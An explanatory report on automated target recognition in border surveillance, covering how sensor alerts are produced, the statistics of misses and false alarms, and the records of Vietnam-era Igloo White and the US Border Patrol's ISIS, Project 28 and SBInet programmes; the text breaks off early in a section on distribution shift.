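# Automated target recognition in border defence: missed intrusions, false alarms and their consequences

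## How a border alarm is produced and how its errors are counted

Automated target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as person, vehicle, animal or drone. Border forces run it on the output of radars, buried ground sensors and cameras. The software does the first sorting because borders are long, nearly everything that moves along them is harmless, and no force has enough people to watch every screen all night. When it finds something of interest, it issues a cue, which is a signal that directs an operator, a camera or a weapon to a place or object.

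The software can make two kinds of error. A miss, or false negative, is a real intrusion that triggers no alert. A false alarm, or false positive, is an alert raised when no threat of the kind sought is present. Either can lead to deaths, and adjusting the software to reduce one usually increases the other. The harm depends partly on the quality of the software, but at least as much on how rare intruders are and on how guards respond to an alert.

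### One event, from sensor to response

Suppose a person walks across open desert at night, a mile from an autonomous surveillance tower on the US–Mexico border. The tower's radar receives an echo from something moving. At this point the system has almost no information. Course notes from Sandia National Laboratories (2015), a US nuclear-weapons laboratory that also tests security sensors, describe a detection as "only a switch closure in a sensing circuit".

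Next, tracking software links the echoes from successive radar sweeps into a track, an estimate of one object's position, speed and direction. Echoes from a person walking form a line across the map, while those from bushes moving in the wind do not, so tracking already removes some unwanted echoes.

The track then cues a camera. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the parent agency of the Border Patrol, described this sequence in its 2020 announcement *Autonomous surveillance towers along the southwest border*. The radar detects movement, the camera turns to the spot, and algorithms search the imagery for people, vehicles and other items of interest. The classifier, the part of the software that assigns the class, typically gives each candidate object a score. If the score for "person" exceeds a set threshold, the system raises an alert.

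A human becomes involved only at this stage. According to the federal programme description in HigherGov's *CBP - Autonomous Surveillance Towers*, agents do not need to watch screens, because the system produces audible and visual alerts in a web interface and a mobile application. Construction Dive reports that an agent looks at the image and makes the final decision on what the object is and whether it poses a threat. The agent may then send a patrol, keep watching or dismiss the alert. If the sensor serves a remote-controlled gun, the operator may also decide to fire.

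The practice of using one device to direct another is much older than the present software. Ground sensors had been supposed to turn cameras towards intruders for more than twenty years, but this never seemed to work, Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told The Markup for *The future of border patrol AI is always watching* (2024). The newer towers overcame this by combining radar, camera and classifier on one mast. Some vendors now offer enough computing power to recognise images on the tower itself. Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026) reported one such design by the contractor GDIT.

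Researchers divide the software's work into three stages. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces this classical design to Lincoln Laboratory in 1993. It was built for synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which produces images of the ground from aircraft or satellites, but the same logic applies to other sensors. A fast prescreening pass discards regions that plainly contain no target. A discrimination stage then removes natural clutter from the remaining candidates, and a classification stage assigns a category to whatever is left. Early papers used "detection" to mean prescreening alone, whereas later ones also include discrimination.

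Defense Daily reported that the autonomous towers can "detect and identify" people out to 1.5 miles and vehicles beyond 2.5 miles, but detection and identification are different tasks. The training slides of the US National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025) separate detection (something is there) from categorization (is the alarm real or a nuisance?) and from identification (what exactly is it?). A camera can detect something at a distance where a person and a deer both appear as a few blurred pixels, so a range figure is of little use unless the reader knows which of the three tasks it refers to.

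The same slides lay down that there is "no detection without assessment", assessment being the check on what set off the sensor. Bishop (2008), in *Introduction to Interior and Exterior Sensors*, a Sandia course, writes the rule as a product:

P_D = P_S × P_A

The probability of detecting an intruder is P_S × P_A, where P_S is the probability that the sensor responds to the intruder and P_A is the probability that the assessment is correct. If a sensor responds to 90% of crossings and operators assess 80% of its alarms correctly, the detection probability is 72%, though the sensor's manufacturer can vouch only for the 90% response rate.

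### What the sensors measure and what confuses them

Bishop sorts sensors into passive ones, which only receive energy, and active ones, which also emit it. A seismic sensor is a passive sensor that sits in the soil and converts ground vibration into an electrical signal. Footsteps appear in the signal as a series of pulses, whether they come from people or cattle. Distant trains and lorries also shake the ground, as does wind moving the roots of trees and bushes. Since the signal contains no picture, somebody has to point a camera at the place or drive there to learn what caused it.

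Radar is an active sensor that sends out radio waves and calculates an object's distance from the time the echo takes to return. A shift in the echo's frequency shows how fast the object is approaching or receding. Radar works equally well in darkness and can cover miles of open country. But it measures reflection and motion, so a deer can return much the same echo as a person. Waving foliage, rain and birds also produce echoes, and hills and buildings leave blind areas behind them.

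A thermal camera detects the infrared radiation that warm objects emit, so it needs no light. The detector turns this radiation into a map of temperature differences. *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems* (Bowen, Sohinki and Potter, 2017), a guide for operators of US nuclear facilities, gives the working band as wavelengths of 3 to more than 30 microns. Animals, engines and rocks heated by the sun are also warm, and Bowen and colleagues note that heat sources of no interest can distract the user and may require a response.

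Distance makes thermal images harder to interpret, especially for software. *Deep Learning based Infrared Small Object Segmentation* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes long-range targets as tiny, blurred and barely stronger than the noise around them. Deep neural networks recognise objects by condensing an image, layer by layer, into more abstract features, and the background or a larger object gradually swamps a small one in the process. Labelled long-range infrared images are also scarce, because few people outside specialised work collect them.

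The older technique for daylight cameras is video motion detection, which Bowen and colleagues describe. The software stores one frame and compares the next with it. If the brightness of part of the scene has changed, and a further frame confirms the change, the software groups the changed pixels into a blob and tests the blob's size, speed and direction against rules for what counts as an intruder. The rules have to account for distance, since a person near the camera fills many more pixels than one far away. One way to set the scale is for the installer to record a person's height in the image at three or four distances.

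A distant person who takes up a tenth of the screen's height may cover only 0.25% of its area. A detector sensitive enough to register so small a change also registers many other things. Bowen and colleagues list large changes of light, reflections, shaking or unfocused cameras, low contrast, moving trees, large birds, blowing snow and driving rain. Learned classifiers now do much of what such hand-written rules did, but they receive the same pixels. Vendors told Axios, for *San Diego's "virtual border wall"* (2023), that the towers' software distinguishes people from animals. It may well do so most of the time, but an operator needs to know how often it fails and how many animals pass in a day.

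### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, works through an invented cargo scanner that serves as well for a border. The scanner examines 10,100 items, of which 100 contain a bomb. It raises an alarm for 90 of the 100 bombs and for 500 of the 10,000 harmless items. Four numbers describe the result:

- The hit rate, or probability of detection, is the share of real threats that raise an alert: 90 out of 100, or 90%.
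- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless objects that raise an alert: 500 out of 10,000, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are real threats: 90 out of 590, or about 15%.
- The base rate is the share of all objects that are real threats: 100 out of 10,100, or about 1%.

Cazares calls the first two the developer's view and precision the operator's view. Developers know which test items contain a bomb and check how the machine classified them, while operators start with an alarm and want to know whether it is real. The invented scanner does well on the developer's measures, yet five of every six alarms it gives the operator are false. According to Cazares, buyers in the US defence and homeland-security departments often don't grasp this at once, although statisticians have long known it.

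Lowering the alert threshold lets weaker scores raise an alert, so the system alerts to more intruders but also to more cows. Plotting the hit rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. The curve runs from the corner where the system never alerts (both rates 0%) to the corner where it alerts to everything (both 100%). A better classifier has a curve that rises more steeply from the first corner. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its existing curve, and reaching a better curve requires better sensors or a better classifier. A hit rate quoted without its false-positive rate is therefore nearly useless, since any system can reach 100% by alerting to everything.

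The term "false alarm" is used in different ways. In the statistical sense, it means any alert without a threat, including nuisance alarms, which are set off by something real but harmless. Security engineers often exclude nuisance alarms from the term. Bowen and colleagues make this distinction, defining a false alarm as one "without apparent cause", generally the fault of the sensor's electronics or wiring. The US Department of Energy's glossary lists wind, lightning and thunder as typical known causes of nuisance alarms. Sandia National Laboratories reverses the statistical usage by treating false alarms as a subset of nuisance alarms. In its example, a rabbit sets off a sensor and appears on the assessment camera. The sensor worked correctly, but nobody was intruding.

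The wide sense of "false alarm" is the useful one for operators, because an alarm takes up the same two minutes whether a rabbit or a loose wire caused it. Engineers need to know the cause, since a better classifier may prevent alarms caused by rabbits but not those caused by loose wires. *A Nuisance Alarm Data System for Evaluation of Intrusion Detectors* (Ream, 1990) described a Sandia system that collected such evidence by storing every alarm with its assessment and the weather at the time. Even so, "no visible cause" is a weak finding because, as Bowen and colleagues point out, whatever caused the alarm may have left the picture before the image reaches the monitor. A log can therefore record a real intruder as a false alarm, which makes its count of hits one too low and its count of false alarms one too high.

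The false-positive rate may also be undefined outdoors, because computing it requires a count of the harmless objects that correctly raised no alarm. That count is easy for a cargo scanner, which receives separate boxes, but a radar receives a continuous stream of echoes. Cazares asks how often such systems should get credit for declaring nothing when nothing was there. One can divide the ground into sections and count those that correctly raised no alarm, but the rate then depends on whether a section is ten metres long or one. Practitioners therefore count false alarms per hour, per day or per kilometre. The design goal in Bowen and colleagues is at most one false alarm and one nuisance alarm per zone per day. That is a modest number for a single fenced site, but a border with 500 such zones could meet the goal in every zone and still produce 1,000 useless alarms a day.

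Testers estimate the hit rate from staged crossings, and there are seldom many of them. According to Sandia National Laboratories, a sensor that passes 30 out of 30 tests has shown a hit rate of at least 90%, with 95% confidence, because a sensor with a true rate of 90% would pass all 30 only about 4% of the time. Showing a rate of at least 97% with the same confidence takes 99 passes out of 99. These results hold only for the conditions of the test, including the weather, terrain, sensitivity setting and behaviour of the person playing the intruder. Sandia's notes warn students about salesmen who quote a hit rate of 0.97 without these details.

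### Why most alerts are false

In a hypothetical example, tracking software follows 10,000 moving objects a day along a stretch of border, and 10 of them are intruders. The classifier has a hit rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%.

On an average day, 9.5 of the 10 intruders raise an alert, and so do about 200 (2%) of the 9,990 harmless objects. The operators receive about 209 alerts, so precision is 9.5 divided by 209, or about 4.5%. At two minutes an alert, they spend about seven hours a day checking, nearly all of it on animals, farm workers and shadows.

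On a quieter stretch with one intruder a day, there are still 200 false alerts a day, but the true ones fall to 0.95. Precision drops to about 0.5%, although the software and its settings are unchanged. For half of all alerts to be real at ten intruders a day, false alerts would have to fall to 9.5 a day. That would require a false-positive rate of about 0.095%, roughly a twentieth of the current rate.

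Raising the hit rate hardly improves precision. If the classifier caught all ten intruders, precision would rise only from 4.5% to 4.8%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same point about break-ins to computer networks, where harmless events outnumber hostile ones by even more. He assumed a million log entries a day, 20 of them traces of an attack. With a perfect hit rate and one false positive per 100,000 harmless entries, about two thirds of the alarms are real. Cutting the hit rate to 70% lowers that share only to 58%. With a perfect hit rate but one false positive per thousand harmless entries, it falls to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than misses, limit what such a detector can do. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test alone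 and ignoring how rare the event is.

Two figures often given in test reports hide the problem. One is accuracy, the share of all objects that the software classifies correctly. It is 98% in the example, but a system that never raised an alert would score 99.9%, since only 10 of the 10,000 objects are intruders. The other is precision measured on a test set with as many intruders as harmless objects. On such a set, the same classifier, with the same two rates, reaches a precision of about 98%. Testing with equal numbers is sensible, and Cazares recommends it to save money, provided that someone then recalculates precision for the base rate expected in service.

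The buyer has some choice over where to set the threshold. The table shows three invented settings of one classifier, each applied to the same 10,000 objects, including 10 intruders.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-positive rate | Intruders missed per day | Alerts per day | Precision | Checking time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 3 | 17 | 41% | 34 minutes |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 0.5 | 209 | 4.5% | 7 hours |
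| Low | 99% | 10% | 0.1 | 1,009 | 1% | 34 hours |

Going from the middle setting to the low one catches four more intruders every ten days but adds 27 hours of checking each day. The same step looks harmless on the ROC curve because the curve shows only rates, not the number of objects each rate applies to.

Letting one system cue another, as the towers already do, raises precision without missing so many intruders. Cazares adds a second, more expensive scanner to the cargo example and sends it only the 590 items that set off the first. It confirms 88 of the 90 bombs and wrongly flags 20 of the 500 harmless items. Precision rises from 15% to 81%, while the overall hit rate slips from 90% to 88%. Much of the gain comes from the higher base rate. The first scanner has already removed most of the harmless items, so about one in seven of those left is a bomb, instead of one in a hundred. The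 second scanner never checks the ten bombs that the first missed, so the first stage has to be the sensitive one. The second stage also has to measure something different, because pairing a radar with a camera achieves little if both mistake the same cow for a person.

### Where to set the threshold

Choosing a row from such a table means weighing an hour of wasted work against a missed intruder. Decision theory has a simple rule for this. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form, and *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives the short version.

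Let p be the probability that a given object is a threat. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If the system alerts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. If it stays silent, it is wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is p × C_miss. Alerting is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_miss

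Adding p × C_FA to both sides gives C_FA < p × (C_FA + C_miss), and therefore the rule is to alert when

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm from a missed intrusion to the harm from a false alarm, so any unit will do. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is also the default in a good deal of software. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, from the manual of the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that this default is most likely wrong for the task at hand.

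At a border, the answer depends most on what happens after an alert. In the next table, which is also illustrative, the unit is one two-minute camera check, and a missed intruder is weighted the same as 1,000 checks.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Respond when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator checks the camera | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| A patrol drives out | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
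| A weapon fires | 10,000 | 1,000 | 91% |

The average alert in the earlier example has a 4.5% chance of being real. That is easily enough to justify a look through the camera, slightly too low to justify sending a patrol, and far too low to justify a shot. If a force connects a gun to a system tuned for camera checks without changing the threshold or requiring a careful human decision between alert and shot, it makes an error that no improvement in the classifier's average performance will excuse. The 10,000 in the last row expresses a moral judgement. Somebody who thinks shooting a harmless person is a hundred times worse than missing an intruder, rather than ten times, gets a threshold of 99%.

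The rule also shows why the responses should start with the one that takes the fewest resources. A camera check is worth making even when p is very low, and its result changes p. If the operator sees a cow, p falls to nearly zero and no patrol leaves. Seeing a person with a rucksack may raise p to many times the threshold for sending a patrol.

The 4.8% threshold assumes that correct decisions cost nothing, which needs correcting before anyone uses real figures. Elkan warns against measuring costs from different starting points, and a patrol costs 50 whether it finds a cow or an intruder. If an undetected intrusion does 1,000 units of damage and a correct alert costs 50, a miss is only 950 worse than a correct alert, and the threshold rises to 50/1,000, or 5%. The correction is trivial here, but it grows when the response costs nearly as much as the harm it prevents.

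Operators' limited time is a more serious problem. The 0.1% threshold for camera checks equals the base rate in the example, so operators would have to inspect practically every moving object. That is 10,000 checks a day, or 333 hours of work, which would require about 14 people on duty around the clock. The formula treats each check as independent of the others. But once operators have no time left, each additional check displaces another, so a false alarm can cause them to miss an intruder whose alert is waiting in the queue.

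Finally, p has to be a real probability, and a classifier's score often is not. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of intruders and harmless objects, and it gives an object a score of 90%. In the training data, nine out of ten objects with that score were intruders, which is odds of 9 to 1. At the border, only one object in a thousand is an intruder. Elkan proved how to convert the probability when the base rate changes. Here, the conversion multiplies the odds by 1/999, which gives a probability of 0.9%. The object labelled "90% person" on the screen is therefore more than a hundred times as likely to be harmless as to be an intruder. Elkan's proof assumes that intruders and harmless objects each look as they did in training and that only their proportions have changed, which is often untrue outdoors.

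### How the steps multiply

An alert stops nobody. For a patrol to reach an intruder, the sensor must respond, the classifier must recognise a person, the operator must act on the alert and the patrol must arrive in time. Take, again for illustration, success rates of 90%, 95%, 80% and 70%. Then

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.48

Fewer than half of the intruders meet a patrol, although no single step has a very low success rate. A perfect classifier would raise the share only to 50%, while a patrol that always arrived in time would raise it to 68%. Classifier vendors are likely to quote the 95% success rate of the classifier alone, which leaves out the losses at the other steps.

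Multiplying the rates assumes that success at one step does not change the chance of success at the next. In practice the steps are linked. Fog, for example, can weaken the camera image and slow the patrol on the same night. The failures then fall on the same intruders, and the overall success rate is higher than 48%. If each step fails on different intruders, the overall rate is lower. With these four success rates, the true figure could lie between 35% and 70%. Without the assumption, multiplying is reliable only if each rate is measured on the cases that passed the previous step, which requires testing the whole chain together.

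The alarm threshold affects how operators respond as well as what the classifier detects. The National Nuclear Security Administration's slides list the nuisance alarm rate among the quantities that determine the probability of detection, along with sensing and assessment. People who receive many false alarms respond to fewer of them or respond more slowly, which is called alarm fatigue. Suppose a commander lowers the threshold after a missed crossing. The classifier's hit rate rises from 95% to 99%, but the number of alerts also rises, and the share on which operators act falls from 80% to 60%. The whole chain would then succeed against 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 37% of intruders, down from 48%. A test of the classifier would report only the improved hit rate.

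## Ground sensors, from the Vietnam barrier to the US–Mexico border

By 1966 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, had lost faith in bombing North Vietnam as a way to keep soldiers and supplies out of the South. He backed a barrier instead, which became known as the McNamara Line. Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*, an official Air Force history, describes its two parts. The first was a belt of strongpoints, barbed wire and minefields just south of the demilitarized zone between the two Vietnams. North Vietnamese artillery disrupted construction, which stopped early in 1968. The second was an electronic network, Igloo White, that covered the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a web of roads and footpaths through southern Laos. It had its first tests in December 1967 and ran until the end of 1972.

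### Igloo White and the truck count

Aircraft dropped the sensors along suspected routes. Seismic sensors stuck nose-first in the soil, while acoustic ones hung from the trees by their parachutes and transmitted sound. Relay aircraft passed the signals to a surveillance centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where a computer stored them. Analysts called up the data and judged whether they showed a worthwhile target. If so, they alerted a flying command post, and a controller on board sent in the bombers.

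During Commando Hunt, the bombing campaign of 1968–69, analysts had strings of sensors laid in threes along the truck routes. They used the order and timing of the activations to work out a convoy's size, direction and speed, and predicted where it would be at a given minute. The command post converted that point into radio-navigation coordinates. Two or more F-4 jets then flew there in single file and saturated the area with bomblets. The only assessment behind the predicted position was an analyst's reading of the sensor pattern.

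An acoustic sensor picked up sound from every direction and from as far as a kilometre away, so that analyst could hear a truck without knowing where it was. Some of the sound was radio interference. Colonel Lee Burcham, an early chief of targeting at the centre, recalled taped voices that might have come from an air base in Thailand or the Saigon police. In 1971 the Air Force tried 44 detectors that responded to the ignition systems of petrol engines. They agreed with neighbouring sensors about 80% of the time, but nobody on the ground was counting trucks to confirm that either was right. The detectors also mistook lightning for engines and could not detect diesels.

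Engineers found a partial remedy in a later model that combined a vibration detector with a microphone. When the ground shook, analysts in Thailand could switch on the microphone remotely and listen for the cause. The combined model cost $1,452 in 1972, compared with $619 for the plain seismic type.

People on foot were harder to detect than trucks, and the Air Force learned less about detecting them. A separate test against infiltrating soldiers had barely begun when the siege of the Marine base at Khe Sanh drew the sensors away. According to Nalty, the centre therefore could not determine how accurately its equipment would locate men walking the trail.

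The dispute over results was about how many trucks had been destroyed. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed 4,356 trucks and damaged 1,653 in the first Commando Hunt campaign. In the next dry season, it sent two reconnaissance jets over the trail in the early morning to photograph the wrecks. During the first six weeks, the photographs confirmed 7 of 103 reported kills.

Crews may have reported the wrong coordinates for the missing trucks, and standard maps of southern Laos contained errors of several thousand metres. Bad weather sometimes delayed the photography for a day or more, which gave the North Vietnamese time to drag the wrecks into the jungle. So 7% is not a fair estimate of the true kill rate, but the Air Force had no better evidence for the other 96 trucks, and it left its totals unchanged. The North Vietnamese also set out dummy trucks and burned fuel in old carcasses, which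 could make a crew believe it had destroyed a working vehicle.

Any error in the truck count carried over into larger estimates. Analysts credited each destroyed truck with 2.09 tons of lost supplies, or about 9,100 tons for that first campaign. They concluded that only 18% of the cargo entering southern Laos had reached the battlefields of South Vietnam, after adding the losses they assigned to fires and explosions at supply dumps and allowing for supplies that were stored or used to sustain the trail. Their estimate of enemy deaths, which Nalty calls "an exercise in metaphysics rather than mathematics", used similar methods and started from an assumption that air strikes killed 5% of infiltrators.

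The Central Intelligence Agency rejected what it later called a "numbers game". It judged the bombing by whether enemy forces in South Vietnam could still fight when they chose, and it believed they could. Pessimists in Washington argued that those forces needed only ten to fifteen truckloads a day, which seemed certain to get through however many trucks were destroyed. Air Force intelligence and the Defense Intelligence Agency continued to claim success. More sensors would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about the bombing's effects.

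The people who used the sensor reports thought fairly well of them. After the first campaign, the Air Force collected 159 questionnaires from gunship crews, forward air controllers and staff officers. About 35% of respondents described the centre's intelligence as entirely accurate, and only 4% said it was wrong as much as half the time. These are opinions, but they suggest that the system was better at detecting trucks than at determining what happened to them.

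Congress judged the sensor network by how the war was going. Around 1970 Senator Barry Goldwater called sensors "one of the greatest steps forward in warfare since gunpowder". Then, in March 1972, North Vietnamese divisions crossed the demilitarized zone. Representative Joseph Addabbo asked why the Pentagon wanted more money for sensors when US forces had not known that the enemy was coming. Colonel Sheridan Moran of Air Force intelligence replied that the sensors had reported unusual traffic, but conceded that the size and frequency of the convoys had not revealed a switch from infiltration to full-scale invasion. This did not persuade the House Appropriations Committee. By then the network had cost about $2 billion to set up and at least as much again to run, and Nalty concludes that the campaigns it served did no more than inconvenience the enemy.

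That year, General Lucius Clay, who commanded the Pacific Air Forces, doubted that the sensors could be reused to police a ceasefire, as planners wanted. He argued that air-dropped sensors were not effective against people on foot and could not "distinguish between friendly, enemy, and neutral traffic". His objection applies directly to borders, because the Air Force had treated a moving truck on the trail as an enemy truck, and a border force cannot do that in peacetime.

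### Thirty thousand alerts in 2005

The US Border Patrol began burying seismic and magnetic sensors in the early 1970s and soon had many false alarms. In 1988 it added ICAD, a computer system that opened a record, or ticket, whenever a sensor fired. From 1997 Congress funded the Integrated Surveillance Intelligence System (ISIS), a larger scheme to connect the sensors to cameras on tall poles. ISIS had received more than $429 million by 2005, when the Border Patrol had over 11,000 sensors, at about $3,500 each, and 255 working camera sites.

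The fullest account of how this equipment performed is *A Review of Remote Surveillance Technology Along U.S. Land Borders* (2005), by the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The inspectors took every ticket from five 24-hour periods in April and May 2005 in six Border Patrol sectors: El Paso, Laredo and Tucson on the Mexican border, and Blaine, Grand Forks and Swanton on the Canadian border. Of the 32,741 tickets, 31,787 came from sensors.

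| Outcome of sensor alerts | Southwest border | Northern border |
|---|---|---|
| Total alerts | 29,710 | 2,077 |
| Agents apprehended someone | 252 (under 1%) | 5 (under 1%) |
| Intruders present but not caught | 3% | Under 1% |
| Identified false alarm | 34% | 92% |
| Cause not determined | 62% | 7% |

The inspectors wrote that more than 90% of responses to sensor alerts turned out to be false alarms, but that figure excludes alerts whose cause remained unknown. On the southwest border, the Border Patrol established a cause for only 38% of alerts. Of those, 90% came from local traffic, people leaving the country, trains, animals and similar causes, which agents could identify only by investigating. Another 2% came from faulty sensors, repair work or weather. The remaining 8% were real intrusions: 2% ended in an apprehension, and in 6% the intruders turned back, got away or were still waiting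 near the border.

Precision was therefore about 8% among alerts with a known cause. For all southwest alerts, it could lie anywhere between about 4%, if every unexplained alert was harmless, and 66%, if every one was an intruder. The inspectors assumed that the unexplained alerts resembled the explained ones and that only a small percentage came from people crossing illegally. Even on that assumption, 8% of the roughly 18,400 unexplained alerts would be nearly 1,500 intrusions, more than the total in the explained group.

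The true share may well have been higher. When an agent arrived half an hour after an alert, a group walking north would have moved on, while a cow or a parked truck would often still be there. Staff were also most likely to fall behind when many people were crossing. But 1,500 alerts could mean fewer than 1,500 groups, because the Border Patrol often laid its sensors in strings and one group could set off several.

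The review does not show that the 62% were alerts that nobody investigated. The inspectors did blame dispatchers who could not pass on the alert in time, a lack of free agents, and agents who arrived too late, but the Border Patrol's definitions of the three labels involved allow for an investigation in every case. "Unknown" meant that an agent had looked and could not tell what had set off the sensor. "Not Available" meant that an agent had investigated and had no result yet. "Unidentified" meant that someone might have investigated but no agent had reported back.

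Sectors also used these labels differently. One southwest sector filed 10,252 sensor tickets as "Unidentified" and three as "Not Available", while another filed 7,503 as "Not Available" and none as "Unidentified". These records therefore can't be used to reliably count the alerts that nobody investigated. Two of the three southwest sectors produced about 96% of the unexplained alerts. The third evidently either kept up with its sensors or closed its tickets differently.

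The northern sectors explained 93% of their alerts because they had far fewer of them. The inspectors give an average of one alert every ten minutes in the north and one every 44 seconds in the southwest, but these intervals match the totals only if they are averages per sector. Across the three southwest sectors together, a sensor fired about every 15 seconds.

The sample doesn't give a hit rate, because a ticket existed only if a sensor fired or a person reported something, and anyone who crossed unnoticed left no record. Some sensors certainly failed silently. Moisture corroded them, insects got inside and shorted the components, and vehicles crushed them. They had no battery gauge, so staff usually learned that a battery was failing when the sensor's periodic test signal stopped.

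### Why the cameras did not turn

ISIS was supposed to let operators see what had set off a sensor. In February 1999 the head of the immigration service told a House subcommittee that when a ground sensor fired, the designated camera would turn to the spot automatically and an operator could view it immediately. But in June 2004 a DHS under secretary told the Senate that control-room staff positioned the cameras manually. The inspectors found that no camera turned towards a sensor automatically in any sector they visited.

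The Border Patrol had tried to link the sensors to the cameras. In demonstrations, signals passed between sensor and camera, but the camera did not consistently point at the sensor that had fired. The software also could not handle several sensors near one camera firing in quick succession, as they would when a group walked along a string of sensors. The Border Patrol never deployed the link. The contracts for the cameras and for ICAD had not required automatic linking, and a senior official told the DHS Office of Inspector General that the technology had been too expensive when the government signed them.

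Even if the software had worked, it would have helped only where a camera stood within sight of the sensor. Elsewhere, an agent had to drive out to the sensor. Border Patrol officials estimated that their cameras covered about 5% of the border. Another 168 camera sites were incomplete, and installation took 20 months on average, much of it spent on land access and environmental assessments.

Where a camera was available, civilian dispatchers had to read the alert, pick the right camera, steer it towards the sensor and search the picture for a cause, while also handling the agents' radio traffic. At one location, a single dispatcher did all this with 32 cameras. The sector with 32 cameras had only three keyboards that could steer them. If each check took two minutes, an alert every 44 seconds would keep nearly three people busy without a break. The Border Patrol had gained 1,255 agents since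 September 2001, while the number of dispatcher posts had fallen from 244 to 241. One senior sector official said he wanted no more agents until he had more dispatchers to support them.

The cameras could not detect movement or raise an alert, so a person had to be watching the right screen at the right moment. Of 155 camera observations in the southwest sample, 57% led to an apprehension and only 1% were false alarms. But dispatchers opened a camera ticket only after seeing something suspicious, whereas a sensor opened one for every tremor above its setting, and the inspectors themselves warn that comparing the two can mislead. The camera tickets do show failures after detection. In 41% of them, a person had already recognised the intruders, but they turned back, got away or were still waiting near the line.

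### The Border Patrol's defence

Border Patrol officials maintained that ISIS was a force multiplier because it spared a limited number of agents from standing watch along the border. They had no data to prove it, as the inspectors stressed. But some of the officials' objections to the inspectors' measure, the number of apprehensions per alert, were sound. That number depends on how many agents are free, how far they have to travel and how many people are crossing that night, so a sensor can work perfectly and still lead to no apprehensions.

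The officials also argued that cameras deter people from crossing, so a successful camera would lead to fewer arrests. That may be true, but a broken camera also leads to fewer arrests. Distinguishing deterrence from failure requires knowing how many people attempted to cross and how many succeeded, and the officials acknowledged that this information was not easily obtainable.

The best argument for the sensors was that intelligence staff studied patterns of activations over time to decide where to place agents and further sensors. A single false alarm does little harm for that purpose, provided that the background of cattle and local traffic stays fairly steady. Sensors also accounted for 252 of the 723 tickets in the southwest sample that ended in an apprehension, or 35%. Reports from citizens, agents and other agencies accounted for 382, and cameras for 89. Although 92% of the sensor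 alerts with a known cause were false, removing the sensors would have lost about a third of the tickets that led to arrests, unless agents had found those people some other way.

The claim that ISIS kept agents from responding to false alarms has less support. Among the sampled alerts whose cause was identified, most were harmless, and an agent had to investigate to establish that.

### Project 28 and SBInet

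DHS had already decided to replace the system. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reports in *Border Security* (2006) that the department established America's Shield Initiative in September 2004 to address the limitations of ISIS. DHS put the preliminary cost at $2.5 billion. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Mismanagement of the Border Surveillance System* (2007) contains the record of three hearings that a House subcommittee held on the old programme and its successor between June 2005 and February 2006. DHS soon folded the successor into a still larger scheme. In September 2006 it hired Boeing to build SBInet, a network of towers, radars, cameras and ground sensors feeding a common picture of the border.

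The first instalment, Project 28, put nine mobile towers along 28 miles of the Arizona border around Sasabe, for about $20 million. Radar would now do most of the detecting, covering the gaps between buried sensors and showing where to point a camera. But GAO told Congress in October 2007 that rain was setting off the new radars and that their data was taking too long to appear on command centre screens. Project 28 had been due in June 2007, but DHS did not accept it until February 2008, and described it as a proof of concept.

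A false radar track in such a system diverts the camera, which does more harm than an extra entry in a log. The camera can point in only one direction at a time, so while it is aimed at a bush moving in the wind, it covers nothing else. If the picture arrives late, a walking person may have left the frame. The ISIS engineers had faced a similar problem when several sensors around one camera went off, and a radar that reports dozens of moving objects makes it worse.

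SBInet covered only 53 miles of the Arizona border. In January 2010, GAO reported that testers had found about 1,300 defects between March 2008 and July 2009, and that new defects were generally appearing faster than Boeing could fix the old ones. Testers had also rewritten many test procedures during testing, which makes any passing results less reliable. DHS cancelled the programme in January 2011, after spending about $1 billion, saying it did not meet the department's standards for viability and cost-effectiveness.

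After forty years, someone at the Border Patrol still had to go to each alert, or at least look into it, to learn what had caused it. CBP later bought the image classifiers on its autonomous towers to do this job. Such software can rule out a cow or a train, but it has more trouble with the "local traffic" in the 2005 sample, because recognising a person or a truck does not distinguish a rancher from an intruder. The inspectors did not separate animals from people among the roughly 10,000 identified false alarms in the southwest, so their figures cannot show how many of those alarms even a perfect classifier would have prevented.

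## Why target classifiers do worse in the field than in tests

Published target classifiers often score above 99% in tests. These scores are usually genuine, but they come from images that closely resemble the training images, and a border camera soon records scenes that don't. Engineers call this difference between training data and working conditions distribution shift. Its effect on performance depends on what has changed, and researchers have measured only a few kinds of change.

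### Training and scoring a thermal detector

*YOLOatr* (Safdar, Akram and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for thermal cameras on military vehicles. The detector is based on YOLOv5, a widely used neural network that locates and classifies all the objects in an image in a single pass.

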